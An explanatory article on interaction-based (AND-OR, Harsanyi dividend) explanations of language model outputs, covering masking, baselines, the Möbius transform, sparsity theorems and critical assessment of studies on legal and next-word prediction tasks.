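# Interaction-based explanations of large language model outputs and reasoning

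## What is an interaction-based explanation of a language model?

An interaction-based explanation attributes a single answer from a large language model to individual words in the prompt and to combinations of them. It takes a number that measures how strongly the model favours the answer and writes it as a sum. Each term is the contribution, positive or negative, of one word or set of words. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed the AND-OR form of the method and has applied interaction-based explanations to language models since 2023.

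People want these explanations because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and accuracy tests measure only whether answers are correct. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and Bob then strikes the fatal blow with a shovel. The right judgment for Andy is "assault", but the model in the example reached it partly because of Bob's shovel. A model that reasons this way could badly misjudge a defendant who merely stood near someone violent.

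### From a prompt to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Because the model calculates with numbers, it first converts each token in the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers set during training, and uses these embeddings as the starting point for the rest of its computation.

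Log-odds are easier to split into a sum than probabilities because they are not confined to the range from 0 to 1. A token's log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the token's probability and 1 − p is the combined probability of all other tokens. A probability of 50% gives 0, 90% gives about 2.2, 99% gives about 4.6, and anything below 50% gives a negative number. When an answer has several tokens, Chen and colleagues add up the log-odds of its tokens, computing each one given the earlier tokens of the answer. The total is the output score, which the explanation has to account for. Both the score and the explanation are specific to one prompt and one target answer.

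A researcher can find out what a word contributes by removing it and seeing how the model's score changes. Deleting the word would shorten the sentence and shift every later word, so the researcher masks it instead, keeping its place but replacing its embedding with a fixed baseline vector. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) says this vector represents a "no-information state". The unit that is kept or masked, called an input phrase here, can be a single word, a group of words such as "with an axe", or a short sentence. Ten input phrases allow 1,024 masked versions of a prompt, including the one with nothing masked and the one with everything masked. The explanation is computed from the model's scores on these versions.

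### One word at a time, or words together

Attribution, the more familiar way to explain a score, divides it among the words and gives each word one number. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) notes that attributions are useful for checking, for example, whether a sentiment model relies on words that connote race, gender or religion. But it adds that they reveal nothing about a network's logic beyond the importance of individual features. It gives the example of negation, which should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies.

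Take a model that judges film reviews, and let the output score be its log-odds for the answer "positive". Suppose the only words that matter in some review are "not" and "bad", and that the scores come out like this:

| Words kept | Output score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 50% |
| "not" | −0.2 | 45% |
| "bad" | −2 | 12% |
| "not" and "bad" | +1 | 73% |

The score is +1, but if the two words worked independently, their effects would add up to −2.2, a strongly negative score. The difference of +3.2 arises only when both words are present, and it is the interaction effect of the pair. The full explanation of the score is then −0.2 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +3.2 for the two together.

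An attribution method has to assign the 3.2 to individual words. The Shapley value, a very common rule, averages what a word adds to the score over all the orders in which the words could enter. "Not" adds −0.2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after "bad", which averages to 1.4. "Bad" adds −2 if it comes first and 1.2 if it comes after "not", which averages to −0.4. These averages sum to +1, as they should, but someone who saw only them would think "not" is a fairly positive word and "bad" a slightly negative one.

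The figures in the table are invented, but real networks show the same pattern. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two networks they had trained to judge sentiment. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and its interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler network, trained from scratch, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". (Their method uses derivatives rather than masks, so its numbers are not directly comparable to the 3.2 above.) They also built a network on which attribution fails altogether. It has two inputs, and its output is high when exactly one of them is on. Their attribution method gave the same results when both inputs were on as when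 both were off, but the pairwise interaction differed between the two cases.

The effect of "not bad" is an AND interaction, which affects the output score only when all the phrases in its set are present. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of "take it easy", where masking any of the three words destroys the meaning "calm down". An OR interaction affects the score when at least one of its phrases is present. The paper's example is a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative.

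Using both AND and OR interactions can make an explanation simpler and less misleading. Suppose "boring" and "disappointing" each lower the score by 1 when they appear alone, and lower it by a total of 1 when they appear together. A single OR interaction of −1 describes this completely. With AND interactions alone, the explanation needs −1 for each word and +1 for the pair. These add up to the correct total, but the +1 wrongly suggests that the two complaints together amount to praise.

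The number of phrases in an interaction is its order, so "not bad" has order two and a single phrase has order one. A positive effect raises the score of the target answer and a negative effect lowers it. An interaction's strength is the size of its effect, ignoring the sign. Ten phrases allow 1,023 AND interactions and as many OR interactions. The explanation is readable only if nearly all of these are close to zero, so that a few strong ones, called salient interactions, account for most of the score. Lou and colleagues report that one prompt usually has 50 to 150 salient interactions, which is still rather a lot to read.

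### Origins in game theory

The arithmetic behind "not bad" comes from economics. Cooperative game theory studies how players might divide something they earn jointly. Every coalition of players has a worth, the amount it can secure by itself. John Harsanyi introduced the idea of a coalition's dividend in 1959, as Dehez (2015) recounts in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, and returned to it in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963). A coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. For two players, this is their joint worth minus their separate worths. If the players are words and the worths are output scores, this is the calculation that gave 3.2.

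Harsanyi also showed that splitting every dividend equally among the members of its coalition yields the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953. Adding half of 3.2 to −0.2 gives 1.4, and adding the other half to −2 gives −0.4, the same attributions as before. The attributions therefore include the interactions, but the interactions can't be recovered from them. Applying this method to language models also requires a researcher to simulate the absence of a word by choosing a baseline, whereas in economics a player can just stay out of a coalition.

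Because every combination has a dividend, there are far too many to read, so many researchers have worked on indices that stop at a chosen order, such as pairs. These indices need a rule for handling the effects of larger combinations, and more than one rule is possible. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the natural axioms that single out the Shapley value for individual features allow many different indices once features may interact. The Shapley interaction index, proposed by Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens in 1999, does not require the values to add up to the total. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues does. Its values below the chosen order are Harsanyi's dividends, and it assigns the effects of all larger combinations to those at the chosen order, which Tsai and colleagues think favours these far too much. Their own index, Faith-Shap, uses the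 values whose sums best approximate the model's score across all subsets of features.

Zhang's group instead kept Harsanyi's dividends at every order and tried to shorten the explanation by discarding the weak ones, which works only if most are weak. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) reported in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that most are. For most of the neural networks they examined, 10 to 100 combinations were enough to approximate the output on masked inputs. They also noted that this sparsity depends partly on the baseline values used for masking, and that how best to choose those values was an open problem.

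The group called the surviving combinations "concepts", which implies more than the mathematics establishes. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, conceded that there was no solid guarantee that interactions represent meaningful concepts, and offered experiments instead. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) also acknowledges that no theory ensures an exact fit with concepts in human cognition.

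### The first study of a language model

Nobody knew whether the sparsity would also appear in a language model. In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) suggested that having so many parameters might produce much more complicated patterns, or that more sophisticated training might produce fewer and cleaner ones. They tested only OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023.

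Their set-up was simpler than the group's current one. They explained the log-odds of the model's most probable next word. They masked words with the model's padding token, a meaningless filler, whereas Chen and colleagues use a trained baseline vector. They also used only AND interactions. Li and Zhang's note that added OR interactions appeared the same month, as a summary of techniques from work on a network that plays the board game Go.

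Shen and colleagues had the model generate sentences about physics, medicine, art, machine learning and other subjects, and computed the effects of the word combinations in each. A few effects were strong and the rest were near zero. They used only the strongest 50, 100, 150 or 200 interactions to predict the model's score on all the masked versions of a sentence. The predictions followed the real scores, usually more closely when more interactions were kept. The evidence is limited to plots for individual sentences, which make sparsity plausible for this model but don't show how general it is.

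The paper also tests whether similar sentences share interactions, using pairs such as "Diabetes is a disease that affects the body's ability to use" and "Diabetes is a condition that impairs the body's ability to use". It scores the overlap between each pair's strongest interactions from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical effects). The average score was 0.57 for the top five interactions and 0.42 for the top thirty. The paper calls this high transferability, which seems generous for sentences that are nearly paraphrases. The measure also counts only interactions among words that both sentences contain, so it leaves out any that involve "disease" or "condition". The paper gives no score for unrelated sentences for comparison.

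Shen and colleagues listed the strongest interactions behind four predictions that looked correct. Where the model continued "as described by Newton's laws of" with "motion", "laws" alone had an effect of 5.99 and "Newton's" alone 3.73, while the pair added 1.10. Where the model continued "through electrical and" with "chemical", the pair "electrical" and "and" had the strongest effect, at 4.82. They judged most of the listed interactions consistent with human cognition, which seems right, though this is a judgment by eye. In three of the four sentences, the strongest effect came from a single word, the kind of effect that least needs interactions to explain it.

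The paper's last experiment examined mistakes. Given the prompt "Physicist Isaac Newton was born in the village of", the model wrote "Newton" instead of Woolsthorpe-by-Colsterworth. The word "Newton" in the prompt had by far the largest effect, 6.26, compared with 1.57 for the interaction between "village" and "of". This traces the error to a word in the prompt, but doesn't explain why the model lacked the correct answer. The paper suggests that OPT-1.3B might not have been trained on biographies, but this is a guess that interactions can't confirm.

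Shen and colleagues had a better test of their explanation for the other mistake. The prompt was a riddle about Mike's mum, who has three children, two of them called Luis and Drake, and the model named the remaining child as Drake. The word "Drake" had an effect of 6.94. Shen and colleagues traced the mistake to a line break at the start of the prompt, which interfered with the model's handling of the word "Mike". When they removed it, an effect for "Mike" appeared and the model answered correctly.

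## How are AND and OR interactions computed?

With AND interactions alone, as in the study of OPT-1.3B, one formula turns the model's scores into effects. Once OR interactions come in, researchers also have to settle how much of each score to explain with each kind. Chen and colleagues and Lou and colleagues both do this in six steps:

1. Choose n input phrases in the prompt, usually ten.
2. Run the model on all 2^n masked versions of the prompt and record the output score for each.
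3. Split every score into an AND part and an OR part.
4. Turn the AND parts into AND effects with one formula, and the OR parts into OR effects with another.
5. Adjust the split until the strengths of all the effects add up to as little as possible.
6. Drop the effects whose strength falls below a threshold.

The target answer stays the same for every masked version of the story. If the answer is "assault", every version gets a score for "assault", even when so much of the story is missing that the model would answer something else.

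The language model runs only in the second step, and everything afterwards is arithmetic on the recorded scores. Ten phrases require 1,024 runs, and each additional phrase doubles that number. Lou and colleagues report that the arithmetic takes 30 to 60 seconds per prompt on ordinary processors.

### Choosing the phrases

In the legal study, two senior legal experts picked ten informative phrases from each case. For the case of Andy, Bob and Charlie, these were "morning", "had an argument", "chased", "with an axe", "bit", "slightly injured", "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death". Chen and colleagues also made sure that masking all ten would substantially change the judgment. This confirms that the chosen phrases matter to the model, but other phrases may matter too. Without experts, Lou and colleagues excluded words with little meaning, such as articles and prepositions, and picked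 ten of the remaining words at random. If a word consisted of several tokens, they masked them together.

The other words stay unmasked in all 1,024 versions of the prompt. In the legal study, these include the names, the words between the chosen phrases, and the question after the facts, which ends with "The specific charge is" for the model to complete.

Background words still influence the model, but they get no effects of their own. Some of their influence is included in the explanation's starting level, which is the score when all the chosen phrases are masked. The rest is included in the effects of the chosen phrases. In the review with "not" and "bad", choosing both words gave "bad" an effect of −2 and the pair an effect of +3.2. If a researcher instead chooses "bad" but leaves "not" in the background, adding "bad" raises the score from −0.2 to +1. "Bad" then gets an effect of +1.2,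 the sum of −2 and 3.2, because its effect now includes its interaction with "not". This figure correctly describes what "bad" does after "not", but a reader who forgot about the background would think that "bad" is positive on its own.

### What replaces a masked phrase

The baseline vector is a list of numbers as long as an embedding. The two obvious candidates, a list of zeros and the average of many inputs, may still carry information for a network.

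Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, use pictures of birds to explain the problem. Suppose a network recognises a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together. If masking only blurs the forehead, part of the effect remains, and the calculation wrongly attributes it to the eyes and beak alone. Black patches can also distort the result, because several together may form a black line that the network reacts to.

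They also give a numerical example. The formula (p − 2)(q − 3) stands in for the network, and the inputs are p = 3 and q = 4, so the score is 1. If masking sets p to 2 and q to 3, masking either input brings the score to 0, and the whole explanation is one AND interaction of 1 between p and q. If masking instead sets both inputs to 1, the score is 2 with both masked, −2 with only p kept, −1 with only q kept, and 1 with both kept. The explanation then has a starting level of 2 and effects of −4 for p, −3 for q and +6 for the pair. These numbers fit all four scores exactly, but they present a simple product as a sum of large effects that mostly cancel out.

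For products of this kind, Ren and colleagues prove that m wrong baseline values can turn one interaction into up to 2^m, and that the extra ones are mostly of lower order than the original. This suggests looking for the baseline that leaves the fewest salient interactions. Recounting the interactions for every candidate would take far too long, so they instead reduce a quantity that is faster to compute. It reflects how much each input adds to the score when few other inputs are present, and so captures mainly low-order effects. Training starts from a guess, such as zeros, and changes the baseline in many small steps that each lower this quantity, while the network stays fixed.

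The method was tested on 100 generated functions whose correct baseline values could be worked out. The trained values were right at least 98% of the time, whether training began from 0, 0.5 or 1. The test was lenient, though, because the correct values were all 0 or 1 and any trained value within 0.5 of the correct one counted as right. On functions from an earlier study, accuracy was between 87% and 92%.

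They also masked parts of 20 small photographs and measured the masked images' interaction strength as a share of the originals', after subtracting the strength that pure noise produces. This share was 0.12 with the trained baseline, 0.66 with zeros and 0.80 with average values. On 20 images of handwritten digits, the trained baseline had a smaller advantage over average values, at 0.22 against 0.30.

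None of these tests involved a language model. Chen and colleagues adopted the approach and trained their baseline vector to give the sparsest interactions, so the sparsity they find in a language model's interactions is partly due to how they trained the baseline.

### The formula for AND effects

The formulas need a little notation. Let N be the set of all chosen phrases, and let v(T) be the output score when a researcher keeps the phrases in the set T and masks the other chosen phrases. So v(N) is the score of the full prompt, and v(∅) is the score with every chosen phrase masked. The program splits each score into an AND part, a(T), and an OR part, o(T):

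a(T) = 0.5 · v(T) + γ(T)

o(T) = 0.5 · v(T) − γ(T)

The number γ(T), pronounced "gamma", shifts some of the score from one part to the other. Each masked prompt has its own γ(T), so ten phrases give 1,024 values. The two parts add up to v(T) whatever the value of γ(T).

The effect of an AND interaction among the phrases in a set S is

A(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · a(T), with one term for every subset T of S.

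Σ means the terms are added up, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of phrases in S and T. The factor in front of a(T) is +1 if T lacks an even number of the phrases in S and −1 if it lacks an odd number. The subsets include S itself, which lacks none, and the empty set. This operation, called the Möbius transform, gives Harsanyi's dividend without first working out the dividends of all the smaller coalitions.

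For two phrases, the formula takes the score with both, subtracts the score with each one alone, and adds the score with neither. If the AND part is the whole score, "not bad" gets 1 − (−0.2) − (−2) + 0 = 3.2, as before. The formula adds the score with neither because subtracting the two single-phrase scores removes this starting level twice. For three phrases, it takes the score with all three, subtracts the scores of the three pairs, adds the scores of the three single phrases, and subtracts the score with none.

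### Why the effects reproduce every score

On a prompt where only the phrases in T remain, the AND interactions that count are those whose phrases all lie in T. Universal matching for the AND part means that their effects add up to exactly a(T), for every T. (The sum includes the empty set, whose "effect" is the starting level a(∅).)

To prove it, we write out every A(S) in the sum using the formula. Each resulting term is plus or minus a(L), where L is a subset of S and S is a subset of T. We then group the terms that have the same L.

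- If L is T itself, the only possible S is T, so a(T) appears once, with a plus sign.
- If L is smaller, T contains some phrases that L lacks. Each possible S consists of L plus some selection of these missing phrases, and a(L) gets a plus sign if the selection has an even number of phrases and a minus sign if it has an odd number. There are equally many even and odd selections, because adding or removing one particular phrase turns each even selection into an odd one and back. All the terms with this a(L) therefore cancel.

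Only a(T) is left, which completes the proof. It uses no facts about language models and would work for any list of 1,024 numbers.

### OR as AND with the masks reversed

An OR interaction drops out of the score only if all of its phrases are masked, and "all of them are masked" is an AND condition about masks. The formula for OR effects is therefore the AND formula with the kept and masked phrases swapped and the sign reversed:

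O(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · o(N∖T), with one term for every subset T of S.

N∖T is the set of chosen phrases not in T. For an AND effect, the program starts from the fully masked prompt and restores the phrases in T. For an OR effect, it starts from the full prompt and masks the phrases in T. The OR formula has a minus sign because masking removes the effect. If having at least one of two phrases adds 2 to the score, then masking both subtracts 2, and reversing the sign gives the OR effect of +2.

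For a single chosen phrase, the AND effect is the change in a when only that phrase is restored to a fully masked prompt. The OR effect is the drop in o when only that phrase is masked in the full prompt.

Because the OR formula is the AND formula in reverse, the same cancellation argument covers it. The OR effects that apply to a masked prompt add up to o(T) − o(∅). Putting the two parts together gives universal matching in its full form:

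v(T) = v(∅) + the sum of A(S) over all non-empty sets S inside T + the sum of O(S) over all sets S that share at least one phrase with T.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Andy threatened Bob and took his smartphone" and the answer "robbery". Suppose only "took" and "smartphone" are left unmasked. The AND interaction between "took" and "smartphone" counts because both words are present. The OR interaction between "his" and "smartphone" also counts because it requires only one of its words. An AND interaction between "threatened" and "took" would not count because "threatened" is masked.

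### One set of scores, several exact explanations

The proof holds for every choice of γ, so the scores alone don't determine the explanation. With ten phrases, there are 1,024 scores but 2,046 unknown effects.

Suppose a report contains both "robbed" and "stole", and either word is enough for the model to answer "robbery". The score is 0 with neither word and 2 with either one or both.

If γ assigns all of each score to the AND part, "robbed" and "stole" each get an effect of 2, and the pair gets 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. If γ assigns all of each score to the OR part, each single word gets an effect of 0, because masking it alone leaves the score at 2, and the pair gets −(2 − 2 − 2 + 0) = 2. If γ is 0 everywhere, each part receives half of every score, so the explanation contains both sets of effects at half their size.

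| How γ splits the scores | AND effects | OR effects | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything to AND | "robbed" 2, "stole" 2, pair −2 | none | 6 |
| half to each | "robbed" 1, "stole" 1, pair −1 | pair 1 | 4 |
| everything to OR | none | pair 2 | 2 |

Every row reproduces all four scores exactly, but the rows describe different interactions between the two words. In the first row, the words work against each other when they appear together, whereas in the last they are interchangeable.

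Real networks have the same ambiguity. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) describes it as "ubiquitous and unavoidable" because nobody can write down the true split for networks this complicated.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

Researchers handle the ambiguity by choosing the explanation with the smallest total strength. The program searches for the values of γ that minimise the sum of |A(S)| + |O(S)| over all non-empty sets S, where the vertical bars now mean absolute value. For "robbed" and "stole", this selects the single OR effect of 2.

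The sum resembles the penalty in Lasso, a statistical method that keeps a model simple by penalising the sizes of its coefficients. Such penalties tend to push many values to zero, so a small sum usually means few interactions. Li and Zhang introduced the rule because they "believe" a model's output to be a mixture of AND and OR interactions, and consider the most concise mixture the best explanation. This preference for simplicity is reasonable, but it does not measure what happens inside the model.

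The program starts with initial values of γ, computes all the effects, changes γ slightly to lower their total strength, and repeats until the total hardly changes. Each effect is a fixed number plus a weighted sum of γ values, which makes the total strength a convex function of γ. If no small change to γ lowers the total, then no change of any size does, so the program can't get stuck at a poor solution as neural network training can.

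However, several explanations can tie for the lowest total strength. Suppose two phrases work independently and each adds 1 to the score, so the score is 0 with neither phrase, 1 with either one alone, and 2 with both. The natural explanation is an effect of 1 for each phrase. But an OR interaction of 1 and an AND interaction of 1 between the two phrases fit just as well, because only the OR interaction counts when one phrase is present, and both interactions count when both phrases are present. The total strength is 2 either way, so the rule gives no reason to prefer two separate effects to two interactions.

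Whenever two single-phrase effects have the same sign, some of their strength can move into an AND and an OR interaction between the two phrases without raising the total. The explanation produced may then depend on details such as the starting values of γ. Counting the interactions of each order, or judging an interaction by the phrases in it, could therefore give different results for explanations that are equally good by the rule.

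### Small fluctuations and weak effects

A high-order effect combines many scores. The formula for an interaction of all ten phrases adds and subtracts 1,024 of them, so tiny fluctuations in the scores can add up to a large but meaningless effect. Lou and colleagues therefore let the program alter each score slightly before splitting it, if that makes the explanation simpler. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same correction in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, a study of how interactions change when developers train a finished model further on example answers. Both studies limit the alteration to 1% of the difference between the score of the full prompt and the score with all chosen phrases masked, so the effects match the model's scores within that margin rather than exactly.

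The last step is to discard weak effects. Chen and colleagues count an effect as salient only if its strength is more than 5% of the strongest effect. In one of their cases, a man called Andy punches another during a fight, and SaulLM, a language model trained on English-language legal texts, outputs the judgment "assault". The strongest effect, for "threw a punch", is 0.79, so the threshold is about 0.04. Across the cases they plotted, only about 0.5% of effects were salient, or roughly ten per case, far fewer than the 50 to 150 per prompt that Lou and colleagues report. The two studies used different models and texts, and may also have used different thresholds.

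The effects below the line are individually tiny but very numerous. In the punching case, the 50 strongest interactions (28 AND and 22 OR) have an average strength of 0.078, while the remaining 2,000 or so average 0.005. The total strength is therefore about 4 for the top 50 and about 10 for the rest. Leaving out the weak effects is harmless only if their positive and negative contributions largely cancel on each masked prompt. The matching proof doesn't establish that they do, because it applies only to the complete set of effects, so researchers have to compare the shortened list's predictions with the model's actual scores.

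## Do the extracted interactions show what the model uses?

The proof of universal matching holds for any list of 1,024 numbers, so the match is not evidence about the model. If someone replaced the scores with 1,024 die rolls, the effects would reproduce them just as exactly.

The die would differ from a language model in how many of the effects are strong. An AND effect of k phrases combines 2^k scores, and unrelated numbers rarely cancel. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that random noise in the scores gives such an effect a variance 2^k times that of the noise. For all ten phrases, the effect is typically 32 times as large as the noise. If a language model's scores produce only a few strong effects, that sparsity is a fact about how the model responds to masking and could have turned out otherwise,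 so it is the claim to test.

Some published checks test only whether the explanation's scores match the model's. Chen and colleagues plot both sets of scores for all masked versions of a case and find that they agree, which is guaranteed when every effect is included. Zhang and colleagues report matching errors clustered around zero. They derive their tolerance from the 1% by which the program may alter each score, and this limit holds for any network when every effect is included. Such a check becomes informative when researchers leave out the weak effects, as Shen and colleagues did with OPT-1.3B.

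### The sparsity theorem

Ren and colleagues set out to prove that we should expect sparsity. Their theorem covers AND interactions and rests on three assumptions about how the score changes as more of a prompt becomes visible. Let u(m) be the gain in score over the fully masked prompt when m of the n phrases are visible, averaged over all ways of choosing those m phrases.

- Interactions of more than M phrases have no effect, where M is smaller than n.
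- The average gain never falls as more phrases become visible: u(m′) ≤ u(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
- The average gain does not collapse as phrases disappear: u(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · u(m), for some positive constant p.

The smaller p is, the less the model's score can fall, on average, when phrases are removed. Suppose ten phrases together raise the score by 10. With p = 1, sets of five phrases must raise it by at least 5 on average, and single phrases by at least 1. With p = 2, these minimums drop to 2.5 and 0.1.

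Ren and colleagues use the assumptions to derive a limit on the net effect of each order, which grows roughly as n^p. An order's net effect is the sum of the effects of its interactions (all single phrases for the first order, all pairs for the second, and so on), with positive and negative effects offsetting each other. The ratio η is the size of this net effect divided by the total strength of the interactions of that order. If the net effect is 5 and η is 0.5, the total strength is 10. If an interaction needs a strength of at least 0.1 to count as salient, there can be at most 100 salient ones. The bound on the number of salient interactions therefore grows roughly as n^p, divided by the threshold and by η.

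Chen and colleagues summarise the result as a bound of order n^p, with p usually between 1.5 and 2. For ten phrases, n^p is between 32 and 100, compared with 1,023 possible AND interactions. For twenty, it is between 89 and 400, compared with more than a million. A bound of this order can include a constant factor, so the number of interactions could exceed these figures.

The summary also omits η, on which the result depends heavily. If four phrases each add 1 to the score, the average gain is 1, 2, 3 and 4 with one, two, three and four phrases visible, which satisfies the assumptions with p = 1. If three of the six pairs then have an additional effect of +5 and the other three −5, every pair has a strong effect, but these effects cancel in the averages, so the assumptions still hold. The averages depend only on the net effect of each order, so no condition on them can rule out strong effects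 that cancel.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes much higher when positive and negative effects almost cancel, but they say the number of salient interactions stays far below the number of possible ones unless η is "exponentially small". This is more reassuring for long prompts than for ten phrases, which have at most 252 possible interactions of any one order. Heavy cancellation is also common. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset in the legal study, Chen and colleagues found that between 63% and 98% of the interaction strength cancelled out. Their measure pools all orders, so it can't be used directly in the formula, but an η of 0.02 would make the bound 50 times higher than an η of 1.

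Ren and colleagues also say their theory guarantees sparsity without anyone having to compute the interactions. That seems too strong, because η is itself a ratio of interaction effects, so a researcher must extract the interactions before evaluating the bound on them for a particular prompt.

The current method adds OR interactions, and researchers disagree on whether the theorem covers them. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* argues that it does, because an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masks reversed, and Chen and colleagues repeat the argument. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that there is no proof of sparsity for AND and OR interactions used together. Zhang and colleagues present the theorem as a result about AND interactions only.

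The more cautious reading looks right. Reversing the masks also reverses the assumptions, so the OR part of the score would have to drop noticeably as soon as a researcher masks one or two phrases of the full prompt. But OR interactions typically involve phrases that can substitute for each other. In the report with "robbed" and "stole", masking one word leaves the score unchanged and masking both removes all of it, which violates the reversed condition for every p. Yet a single OR interaction explains all the scores. The assumptions are therefore sufficient for sparsity but not necessary, and a short AND-OR explanation may exist even where the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

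### Do language models meet the assumptions?

Ren and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on 1,000 sentences taken from the openings of passages in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia articles. They explained each model's prediction of the next meaningful word by masking ten meaningful words in the sentence in every combination. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one.

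| Model | Sentences in which the average gain never fell | Salient AND interactions, average | Theorem's bound, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

The average gain matched the assumption in most sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5, which is more favourable than the range Chen and colleagues quote. The actual number of salient interactions was about a sixth of the bound. It also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B, so some sentences must have had far more than 29 salient interactions.

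Ren and colleagues discarded sentences in which the full text raised the score by less than 1, 2 or 3 over the fully masked text, depending on the model. The percentages would presumably be lower without this selection, because the average gain can rise only slightly overall when the full text raises the score slightly, and it can't rise throughout when the full text lowers the score.

The evidence on high-order interactions needs a similar qualification. Plots for the three models show effects close to zero at high orders. Before computing these effects, however, the program could alter every score by up to 4% of the difference between the scores for the full and fully masked prompts, to remove random fluctuations. A ten-word AND effect combines 1,024 scores, so these alterations can change it by up to 41 times that difference, which is enough to erase almost any ten-word effect. The simplification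 is reasonable, since the explanation still matches every score to within the same 4% margin. But the plots show only that the scores are close to those of a function without high-order effects, not that the model has none.

Sentences that failed the test of a rising average also had fairly few salient interactions, averaging 43, 80 and 66 for the three models. Interactions in these models are therefore sparse even outside the conditions under which anyone has proved sparsity. Ren and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete training.

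Interactions are not sparse on every task. According to Ren and colleagues, sparsity comes from the task rather than the network's architecture, and interactions are few when a model can still make a reasonable guess from part of the input. Their counterexample is a score over ten inputs that is +1 when an odd number of them is present and −1 when the number is even. Every AND effect is then non-zero, and its strength doubles with each additional input, from 2 for a single input to 1,024 for all ten. As a result, 386 interactions exceed 5% of the strongest effect. Ren and colleagues also trained a small network to judge whether a string of ten digits contained an odd number of ones, and measured values of p between 9.9 and 19.7.

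Some tasks given to language models are very sensitive to small changes in the input. When a model checks a long sum, for example, changing one digit can reverse the answer. Predicting a word in an encyclopedia article and naming the charge in a simple criminal case are less sensitive. Finding sparse interactions on those two tasks is therefore weak evidence that interactions are also sparse when a model does exact calculation.

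### How many interactions are salient?

The published counts for ten phrases range from about 10 to 150 per prompt.

| Study | Interactions counted | Threshold | Salient per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | AND | 5% of the strongest | 29 to 51 of 1,023, on average |
| Chen and colleagues | AND and OR | 5% of the strongest | about 10 of 2,046 (0.5%) |
| Lou and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | AND and OR | no value given | 50 to 150 of 2,046 |

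The threshold probably explains part of the spread. Lou and colleagues compare the interactions of pairs of models and report that a pair has 2 to 22 interactions in common and 58 to 78 that are not shared. The opposite ends of these ranges add up to 80 (2 + 78 and 22 + 58), which suggests that they kept the 80 strongest interactions for each prompt. If so, the total reflects the list length they chose and doesn't measure sparsity.

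When the threshold is set relative to the strongest effect, one dominant phrase raises the threshold for all the others. This may partly explain the short lists in the legal study. Its cases are brief, and experts chose phrases that bear on the judgment, so a phrase such as "threw a punch" can account for much of the score. Lou and colleagues drew their words at random from financial texts and Wikipedia articles, where one word is less likely to determine what comes next. The trained baseline of Chen and colleagues would also tend to shorten their lists.

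Plotting all the effects in order of strength avoids having to choose a threshold. Lou and colleagues plot these curves for twelve combinations of model and dataset, and Zhang and colleagues for another four. All the curves fall steeply and then stay close to zero. Each curve pools the effects from 20 prompts and scales them by the strongest one, so a single prompt with a very large effect can make the other 19 look sparser than they are.

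A steep curve also does not show how much the weak effects contribute together. In the punching case, they had more total strength than the top 50 in SaulLM, and their share was larger still in BAI-Law-13B, a model further trained on Chinese legal texts. In that model, the 50 strongest effects average 0.048 and the others 0.004, so the weak effects have a total strength of about 8, compared with 2.4 for the top 50. If their signs were random, the weak effects would typically add up to about 0.2 on the full prompt, more than half the effect of "threw a punch" in that model (0.34). If most of them had the same sign, they would outweigh the top 50 combined.

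Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing the short list's own predictions, and the test would be stricter on masked prompts that were not used to compute the effects. The standard procedure computes the effects from all 1,024 scores, so even a short list that reproduces those scores is matching data that was used to derive it.

### From scores to inference

Lou and colleagues argue that when very few interactions match the model's scores on so many masked prompts, those interactions are "primitive inference patterns" of the model. This is fair if an inference pattern is a regularity in the model's scores, but it does not show that some part of the network detects "with an axe" and "bit" together. A program that looked up the 1,024 scores in a stored table would have exactly the same interactions without doing any of the model's computation.

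For many purposes the regularity is enough. Someone who wants to know whether Bob's shovel affects the judgment on Andy needs to know how the score depends on the shovel, not how the network produces that dependence. But sparsity does not indicate sophisticated reasoning. A crude scorer that gave each phrase a fixed number of points and added them up would have at most ten interactions, all of them single phrases, which would make it about as sparse as the legal models.

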